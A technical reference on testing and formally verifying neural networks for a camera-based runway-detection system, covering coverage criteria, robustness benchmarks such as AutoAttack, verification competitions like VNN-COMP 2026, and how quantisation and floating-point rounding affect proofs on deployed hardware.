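Testers need a way to tell which behaviour their tests have missed. Structural coverage of the code doesn't help, since almost any image produces 100%. DeepXplore, a testing tool by Pei and colleagues, instead measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. If a second picture activates two of the other three, coverage rises to 87.5%. On most of the networks they tested, a single random input activated less than 10% of the neurons.

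Their argument for the measure uses a picture of a clown. Suppose a network mistakes a face for a car whenever its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. An ordinary test set will probably miss this error, because few people have red noses. Neuron coverage can miss it too. An ordinary face activates "nose" and a red car activates "red", so the two pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination.

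Measured coverage also depends on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a six-neuron network in which the same input produces 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of finer criteria, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys. DeepGauge records the range of each neuron's output on the training data and divides it into equal sections. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 2 in training and the range has four sections, test outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 fall in two of the four, so coverage is 50%. An output of 2.6 falls outside the range and counts towards a separate measure of extreme behaviour.

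Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. In one version, the tester needs two inputs for each pair of condition and decision neurons. Both neurons must switch on or off between the two inputs, while the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer do not switch. Two 300-neuron layers have 90,000 such pairs to test, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ patterns that full coverage would require.

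DeepXplore also generates test images, by taking several networks trained for the same task and changing an image step by step until they disagree, while trying to activate neurons that earlier tests hadn't. Nobody has to label the images, because when the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong. In one case, slightly darkening a road scene made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The method found thousands of errors, but it can't find mistakes that all the networks share.

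### Does higher coverage find more errors?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that such successes probably came from the search for errors rather than from the coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage to two standard search methods. They generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. The correlation between coverage and the number of errors found was strongly positive in only two of 64 results and negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

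*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that a coverage-driven method was less effective than one that follows the gradient of the loss. Retraining networks on coverage-driven test cases increased coverage but did not improve the networks' quality.

Some researchers still defend neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues stressed that they had found a lack of correlation, and that they considered neuron coverage a poor goal for generating tests but not useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven methods find fewer errors, but also found that retraining with the slope-following method does not repair the errors that coverage-driven methods find. The two methods therefore seem to expose different weaknesses, which is a reasonable argument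 for using both.

Another reply was that the early criteria were badly designed. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding tests can lower this measure. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10 for a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test suite is no worse. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but then the order of the tests matters. The same four tests give 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if the ±5 pair does. On real networks, shuffling the test images changed the result by up to 10.42%, so two laboratories could disagree about the same network and images. NLC also has no maximum, so a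 team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

The latest results, for language models, come from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless noisy ones. Guiding the search for errors with three coverage criteria together raised the share of generated inputs that caused errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, but neuron coverage alone raised it only to 16.04%. Coverage was much better at measuring diversity. In 30 of 33 cases, it correctly ranked test sets by the variety of categories they contained.

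These results may not carry over to a camera network, but they fit the earlier ones. A team can reasonably use neuron coverage to notice that its test images are too similar, preferably alongside a measure that doesn't depend on the network, such as the combinations of conditions in the data. No neuron coverage figure should count as a pass mark for safety. The choice of criterion probably matters little for guiding a search. *FuzzInsight* (2026) found that searches reached similar coverage whichever criterion guided them, and that criteria based on how unusual an input is ran almost nine times as fast as neuron coverage.

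### Changing images in known ways

Metamorphic testing uses a known relation between two inputs to check the network's outputs without knowing the correct ones. For example, if the team mirrors an image of the runway, the reported position should be the same distance on the other side of the centreline. Suppose the network reports three metres to the right for the original and 25 metres to the left for the mirror image. With right counted as positive, the two positions should add up to zero, but they add up to −22 metres. At least one must therefore be wrong by 11 metres or more, which is over the nine-metre limit for an 18-metre runway.

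The relation has to be valid, though. Mirroring an image also reverses the number painted on the runway, and a network that fails only on reversed numbers may never fail in flight. Tests of driving networks have the same problem. DeepTest shifts and rotates road images and checks whether the steering angle stays about the same, while DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow. A good driver may steer a little differently in snow, so testers have to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

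Corruption tests add a disturbance such as noise, blur or fog to images that already have labels, and measure how performance falls as the disturbance gets worse. Suppose that in 40 held-out approaches, the network makes no dangerous errors at 10 km visibility, one at 5 km and 12 at 4 km. The operating domain ends at 5 km, so a visibility report that is wrong by one kilometre could put the aircraft in 4 km visibility, which the network can't handle. The team might respond by moving the limit to 7 km, or by collecting more hazy images.

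An unrealistic disturbance can make these results misleading. At a visibility of 5 km, haze leaves about 79% of the contrast of an object 400 m away, but only 9% at 4 km. A program that adds the same amount of grey haze across the whole image therefore makes a near runway too hard to see or a distant one too easy. EASA leaves such details to the developer, so two teams can pass very different fog tests.

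Testers can also search for the worst disturbance. DeepXplore can add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens and choose their positions to cause an error. The most harmful patch may be very unlikely to occur in service, but it can show that the network relies on one small part of the image.

### Searching in simulation

A simulator lets the team vary whole approaches. Suppose the network fails only on wet runways with the sun low on one side, and one in 20,000 simulated approaches has these conditions. The team would need about 60,000 random approaches for a 95% chance of including at least one with them. A search can be much faster. It scores each approach by the network's largest position error, keeps the worst ones, varies them slightly and repeats.

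This works if the error grows gradually as the conditions get closer to the dangerous ones. But if the network's estimate stays within a metre of the true position until it suddenly jumps to a taxiway 80 metres away, the score doesn't show that a failure is near, and the search is little better than random sampling. A better score might be how strongly the network responds to the taxiway. Because the choice of score affects how well the search finds failures, the team should report it along with the number of simulations.

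A failure found in simulation may also not occur in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false alarm and distinguishes it from false confidence, which arises when the simulator is too easy. The team can often expose a false alarm by flying the same approach in a real aircraft, if this is safe. False confidence is worse because the simulation shows no failure for the team to recheck.

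Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap with a small model car and a digital copy of it. The car had a camera and a depth sensor, and two kinds of driving software steered it around obstacles on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in four ways:

- entirely in simulation;
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data;
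- with the real car and real sensor data, into which a computer inserted virtual obstacles;
- entirely in reality.

Pure simulation underestimated how much real runs vary. Using the real car made the movement more realistic, but the simulated sensor data still caused different behaviour. Only the tests that mixed real sensor data with virtual obstacles reproduced the real failures. Differences in sensor data mattered more than differences in how the car moved.

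An indoor test with a model car is weak evidence about aircraft, but the result plausibly applies to the runway system too, since its network works entirely from images. The result suggests the team should insert a virtual vehicle or a patch of standing water into real approach footage before paying for a more accurate flight model.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap and found that only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as both image realism and vehicle behaviour. The other 174 can't show whether more realistic images lead to more realistic test results.

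### How adversarial testing got a common yardstick

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make the network give a wrong output. Unlike random noise, it changes every pixel in the most harmful direction. For example, a colour image with 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the network's score, changing every value by 0.031 in the worst direction moves the score by about 0.95. Changing every value by the same amount in random directions typically moves the score by only 0.017, because most of the effects cancel. A network can therefore pass many random-noise tests and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

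Researchers have proposed many defences, and for years each group chose its own attack to test them. This favoured weak tests, since a poorly tuned attack makes a network look robust. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers and found a similar lack of rigour in the wider field, with little work on making tests repeatable and none focused on defining the test configuration precisely.

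In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four fixed attacks into AutoAttack. Three use the network's gradients in different ways, and the fourth uses only its outputs, so hiding the gradients doesn't protect a network from it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The attacks individually defeat 250, 240, 200 and 100 of those, and together they defeat 300. The robust accuracy is then 60%, but a developer who used only the weakest attack would have reported 80%. According to *RobustBench* (2020), almost all the published defences that researchers tested with AutoAttack were less robust than originally reported.

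RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the common test for its public leaderboard and has released more than 80 of the tested models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard included more than 120 defences by 2022. RobustBench's organisers also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, because developers may otherwise learn to beat the four standard attacks in AutoAttack.

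Researchers agreed more easily here than on neuron coverage. The benchmark defines the question exactly by fixing the images and the size of the permitted change. A change that small doesn't alter the right answer, so a computer can grade the results. Most importantly, a successful attack is a fault that anyone can check, even if they distrust the person who found it. Researchers who compare coverage criteria have nothing equivalent, and Kim and colleagues note that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in networks.

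This agreement covers only a narrow question. A common setting lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 255, and the images come from standard research collections. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that simple programs can detect almost all images altered at this setting, and that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. A runway camera would normally have a much higher resolution than the small images in these collections.

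The setting is also unrelated to most hazards in flight. If a white runway marking has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt 80, the haze described above reduces the difference from 120 to about 11. To do that, it must change at least one of the two values by more than 50, while the limit is 8. A top score on the leaderboard would therefore not show that the network can cope with haze.

AutoAttack is close to a reference method because other teams can repeat it, its conditions are explicit and laboratories should get nearly the same result. It lacks a suitable pass criterion, because the limit of 8 doesn't follow from a safety requirement and the leaderboard only ranks networks. A benchmark for runway images could copy its organisation, with public test images, realistic disturbances of fixed severity and an open invitation to find failures that the standard tests miss.

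### Choosing a test and interpreting a clean result

| Question | Suitable test | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Are the test inputs varied enough? | Neuron coverage, with combinations of conditions | The inputs are varied, whether or not the answers are right |
| Are the answers consistent where no label exists? | Metamorphic tests | These images produced no contradiction under these relations |
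| How quickly does performance fall in worse conditions? | Corruption tests | Performance is acceptable up to a stated severity, if the disturbance is realistic |
| Which combinations of conditions cause failures? | Scenario search | This search found no failure in this simulator with this many runs |
| Can a tiny change alter the answer? | AutoAttack or a stronger attack | These attacks failed within the stated limit, but a better one might succeed |
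| How often will the network fail? | Random approaches that match operation | The failure rate is below a calculated limit |

Only the last test gives a failure rate. The value of a clean result from the others depends on how good the tests are at finding faults, which a team can measure by planting faults and counting how many the tests expose. Kim and colleagues used a tool that imitates common developer mistakes to make 101 faulty versions of image-recognition networks. The standard test images exposed only 44 of them, although some of the planted faults may have been too mild to matter. The runway team could train 20 faulty networks in the same way, for example one without any wet-runway images and one with shifted labels. If its tests expose 18 of them, a clean result for the real network is much stronger evidence than if they expose nine.

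## Proving properties of a network

Testing checks one input at a time, so a network can pass a million tests and still fail on an untested input. A verifier can either prove that the network meets a requirement for every input in a defined set or find a counterexample. It needs both the set and the requirement written as mathematical constraints.

### A worked proof

A property has input constraints, which define the set, and output constraints, which state what must hold for every input in it. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

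y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. Verifiers are usually asked to find inputs within range that make y greater than 2.5. If no such inputs exist, the property holds.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. Both inner sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both reach 2, because the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = −1.

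A linear relaxation keeps the connection by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound has improved because x₂ cancels, but 3 is still too high. The remaining error comes from the gap between the lines and the real function. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each line is at 1.5 while each neuron gives 1.

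Splitting on the signs of the two inner sums removes this gap, because a ReLU is exactly linear once its sign is known:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

A sum of exactly zero fits either row. So y never exceeds 2, and the property holds. If the limit were 1.9, the inputs 1 and 0 would be a counterexample, since they give y = 2.

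### How verifiers search

Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are both forms of bound propagation, which passes limits from layer to layer. It is fast, but the bound is often too loose. Branch and bound tightens it by splitting the problem into cases only where necessary. In the example, it could split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ first. If this sum is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the second at most 2, which finishes that branch. If the sum is positive, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. This takes three cases instead of four.

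A verifier can also split the input range. Linear relaxation then gives a bound of 1.33 for x₁ between −1 and 0, 1.8 for x₁ between 0 and 0.5, and 2.4 for x₁ between 0.5 and 1, all below 2.5. This works well for networks with a few inputs, but an image has thousands of values to split.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving treats the question as a logic puzzle with arithmetic. The solver assumes that y is greater than 2.5 and looks for contradictions. If the first sum were negative, y would be at most 2, so the solver records that the first sum must be positive. The same reasoning shows that the second sum must be positive. But then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. This contradicts the assumption, so y cannot be greater than 2.5. In a large network, one recorded fact can rule out a huge number of combinations.

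All of these methods can become extremely slow. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT as ReLU networks. Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the network's output reaches 1 only if they are all satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and 3-SAT is also NP-complete.

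In practice, the difficulty of proving a property depends heavily on how many neurons can change sign within the input set. One competition benchmark makes properties harder to prove by rewriting networks so that more neurons can change sign without changing the output. A small input set usually leaves most signs fixed, which is one reason researchers like to verify how networks behave under tiny changes to an image.

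Interval arithmetic is sound, because its limit of 4 is correct, but incomplete, because it can't determine whether y stays below 2.5. A method that keeps splitting until every sign is fixed is also complete for ReLU networks. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, claim that it has both properties. A complete method is only guaranteed to give an answer "given enough time", which may be longer than a project allows. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one that answers "unknown" wastes some time.

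### ACAS Xu

The best-known application is to networks that replace the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to ReLU neurons and considers a neuron's positive and negative cases separately only when necessary. They applied it to 45 such networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

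Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, verifiers had to check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks. Three verifiers completed all of them. The property holds in 139 cases, and the verifiers found a counterexample in the other 47.

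These results are much narrower than a proof that the system is safe. The first property applies only if the other aircraft is at least about 55,900 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. These conditions cover about 0.02% of the networks' input range. The properties don't require the networks to agree with the original tables. They also concern single advisories, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response. Sasaki and colleagues describe a separate competition category for such closed-loop behaviour, which VNN-COMP leaves out.

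### Training a network to be provable

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Certified training bounds the network's outputs for slightly changed versions of each training image, often with interval arithmetic, and adds a penalty for the worst output the bound allows. Gradient descent then favours weights that keep the bound tight. But the penalty also includes any looseness in the bound. In the worked example, it would be based on an output of 4 that no input can produce, and training might reduce the penalty by shrinking weights that the network needs.

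Kaulen trained six such networks for VNN-COMP 2026, using recent methods, and tried to verify each one on 10,000 images. Four of them show the cost:

| Images and largest change to each colour value | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for every permitted change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
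| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 out of 255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and networks with ordinary training classify well over 90% of them correctly. Certified training for changes of up to 8 therefore lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and robustness can still be proved for only about a third of the images. The wider network in the second row may seem less robust than the standard network in the first only because of the verifier's time limit. If all its undecided cases turned out to be robust, its proved share would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network.

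Randomised smoothing avoids the verifier altogether. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If at least a share p of noisy copies gives that answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here R is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

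This method works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. More noise gives a larger R but hides more of the picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in 2019 that accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% to 57% and then 44% as they raised σ from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1. They certified 49% of images for changes up to a length of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in such an image, alters each value by about a third of a step on a scale from 0 to 255.

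Smoothing also has drawbacks that the accuracy figures don't reflect. The system estimates p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies only to the vote across noisy copies, so the system has to run the network many times for each image. If the runway system used 1,000 noisy copies of each image, it would have to run the network 10,000 times a second.

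### ISO/IEC 24029

In technical report TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC (2021) sorts ways of assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure whether performance reaches a target on a dataset, formal methods prove a property over a whole domain, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. ISO/IEC advises combining them because each provides only a partial indicator of robustness.

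ISO/IEC (2023) covers formal methods in more detail in 24029-2, a full international standard. It distinguishes four kinds of property:

- Stability is how far the output stays the same when the input changes.
- Sensitivity is how far the output varies.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output.
- Reachability is whether a system controlled by the network can get into a given set of states.

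The runway team's limit of one metre for an image that is 1% brighter is a stability property. A developer can ask whether the network stays below that limit, or how much the brightness can change before the network reaches it. The standard also describes the main types of verifier and how to use them during design, verification, deployment and operation.

This gives formal verification its own international standard, which most methods in this field lack. But the standard covers how to select, apply and manage formal verification methods, so the developer still has to justify the one metre and the 1%.

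### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The entrants chose these benchmarks by vote, and six others went into a second track.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

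| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Instances solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
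| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, solved 94% of the instances. It combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Its team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which might look like an advantage, but Vibecheck scored slightly higher on those seven. More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead comes from one benchmark about traffic signs, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. No tool proved a single property there.

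Vibecheck's second place is the most surprising result. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, created it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the program from their instructions. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, while some tools that had been in development for years had dozens.

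SuperSimple only searches for a counterexample with a standard attack and, if that fails, tries bound propagation, yet it solved 46% of the competition's instances. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The hardest cases were much smaller networks, two vision transformers with only about 70,000 weights each. They use the same kind of architecture as language models, which are vastly larger. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties, although these allowed each colour value to change by just 1 out of 255.

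### How far to trust a verifier

The last column of the table counts both false proofs, which are dangerous, and invalid counterexamples, which mostly waste the developer's time. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. One benchmark, about classifying sentences, accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58, so each tool may have had a single underlying problem. The published counts don't show how many of these penalties were for false proofs.

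A zero in that column also doesn't establish that a verifier is sound. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The score therefore doesn't show whether ACT's result comes from a real advance or a bug.

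SobolBox is a clearer case. It samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs, and its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". It still got credit for 204 of them. Under this scoring, a guess gains points on average if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. That threshold is reasonable for a contest but far too low for an aircraft.

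Two benchmarks can expose wrong answers from a verifier. The 3-SAT puzzles have known answers, half of them satisfiable and half not, and SuperSimple got 14 of the puzzles wrong. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark. Developers should run a verifier on both benchmarks before relying on it for the real network.

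The organisers also made the check on counterexamples stricter. In earlier years they accepted small violations of the constraints, to allow for rounding. Suppose the property in the worked example were that y stays at or below 2.00005. This is true, since the maximum of y is 2. But x₁ = 1.00003, slightly out of range, gives y = 2.00006, which would have counted as a counterexample under a small tolerance. One tool could then have proved the property and another refuted it, with both counted as correct.

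Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the reference calculation rounds too. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so a proof may not hold for the deployed model, which rounds.

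### Common formats and checkable proofs

Verifiers can check each other's results only if they are given the same problem. VNN-COMP uses two file formats for this, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with the first version of VNN-LIB. That version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, and users couldn't specify whether numbers were exact or rounded. It also didn't formally define what a query meant, so nobody could prove that a verifier interpreted one correctly.

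Version 2.0 fixes these faults. A query declares each network with the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. If the query's author chooses the type "real", the verifier may calculate with exact numbers, and the author accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. A query can also refer to several networks. A monotonicity property needs two copies of the same network to compare its outputs for a smaller and a larger input. Roy and colleagues used Agda, a program for machine-checked mathematics, to check the consistency of the whole standard. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track was available in the new version.

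ONNX remains the weak point because it has no formal definition of what each operation calculates. *VNN-LIB 2.0* works around this by stating what any network format must define and leaving the details to ONNX. A working group has been defining a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses since 2024, but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claimed proof is harder, unless the verifier records the steps of its proof. For the worked example, this record would list the four cases in the table and the arithmetic that settles each. When both sums are positive, doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. When only the first is positive, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives the same contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers producing such a contradiction exist whenever a set of linear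 inequalities has no solution. The checking program therefore only has to multiply, add and confirm that the list of cases is complete.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker of this kind for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Such a checker can be much smaller than a verifier, so it should be much cheaper to qualify for use in aviation. It would also matter less who or what wrote the verifier. For example, an engineer could accept a proof from Vibecheck without reviewing its AI-written code. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, but in 2026 tools could still report that a property held without supplying a proof.

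### Proofs about images and correct perception

A proof of local robustness shows that a camera network's answer stays the same for small changes to one test image, but not that the answer is correct. A verifier might well prove robustness for an image in which the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway. ISO/IEC 24029-2 acknowledges that such guarantees don't extend to other images in the dataset. For the runway system, they don't even extend to the next image from the same approach, because the aircraft has moved and some pixels will have changed by far more than the proof allows.

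Verifying more realistic changes is possible but still very limited. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers all the images a camera would record as it moves or turns slightly in an indoor scene, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Supporters of formal verification can reply that the weakness is in the properties rather than the proofs. If each input has a physical meaning, engineers can write properties that cover large parts of the operating domain. Collins Aerospace contributed to VNN-COMP a set of networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Some of the properties for these networks require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 instances in the benchmark. The Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes would probably suit this approach too.

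Researchers have also applied the idea to cameras. For a system that steers a taxiing aircraft, they trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. They joined the two networks into one with only four inputs, so a verifier can prove a property for every position and heading in a given range. Several tools solved all 60 instances of this kind. The proof covers every image the generator can produce but, as with simulated test images, real images may differ, for example if the generator cannot produce images of a wet surface.

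The reply is convincing for networks with a few meaningful inputs. Verifying them comes close to a reference method because the property can follow from a safety requirement and independent tools already produce the same results, as they did on ACAS Xu. For the runway network, proofs can only supplement the test of 30,000 approaches.

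## Carrying the evidence over to the deployed model

The runway team has trained, tested and verified its network on large computers, but the aircraft will run it on a small embedded processor. Several programs convert the network for that processor. Each conversion can change the outputs, so the results of the 30,000 test approaches may not hold for the deployed model.

### From the training software to the aircraft

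The team first exports the network from its training software, usually to ONNX. This format lacks formal definitions and changes regularly. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 versions by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. A proof is therefore incomplete unless it states the ONNX version, which Roy and colleagues say developers sometimes fail to record. According to ONNX's documentation, a file can pass the format's checker and still contain operations that break the specification.

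Even a small mismatch can matter. When a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width, two common conventions for where a pixel lies differ by 1.5 original pixels. If each original pixel covers 0.02°, this shifts the apparent position of a runway four kilometres away by about two metres. An export error can affect whether every earlier result still applies to the deployed model, but the team can often find it by running the same images through the model before and after export.

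Quantisation stores numbers less precisely to save memory and time. The neuron trained at the start of this reference had weights 0.86 and −0.476 and bias 0.16, and gave 0.830 for the inputs 1 and 0.4. Rounding all three values to multiples of 1/127, as an 8-bit format might, changes the output to 0.827. Such errors can add up over many layers. Integers can also overflow. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the designer has to define the result of 127 + 1. Average accuracy may barely change, but robustness results with little margin may no longer hold, and existing proofs apply to the original weights, not the rounded ones.

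Pruning removes weights. Without the weight of −0.476, the same neuron gives 1.02 instead of 0.83, but its output is unchanged whenever the second input is zero. If that input responds only to wet asphalt, most test images won't show the difference. Objective LM-06 therefore requires an assessment of pruning's effect, and the team should do it separately for each important condition. Developers often retrain after pruning to recover accuracy, and then have to start testing again.

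A compiler then turns the model's code into machine instructions, which can change results even though the weights stay the same. Many processors can multiply and add in one step, rounding once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.24 × 4.56 rounds to 5.65, and subtracting 5.65 leaves 0. The combined step keeps the exact product, 5.6544, and leaves 0.0044. A ReLU that receives this result is off in the first case and on in the second. The hardware can also change the order of additions, as it does in training. These effects are usually tiny but can invalidate a proof.

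### Why a proof can fail on the device

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again.

Suppose a neuron calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and a property requires its output to be at least 0.5. In real arithmetic the output is 1, so a proof of the property is correct. A device that adds from left to right outputs 0 and violates the property.

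Many verifiers allow for rounding by moving their lower limits down and their upper limits up. The limits then contain the exact result, but not necessarily every result a device can produce. For example, if a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32-bit floating point, each step is exact, so both limits are 2. A device that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately loses both to rounding and gets 0.

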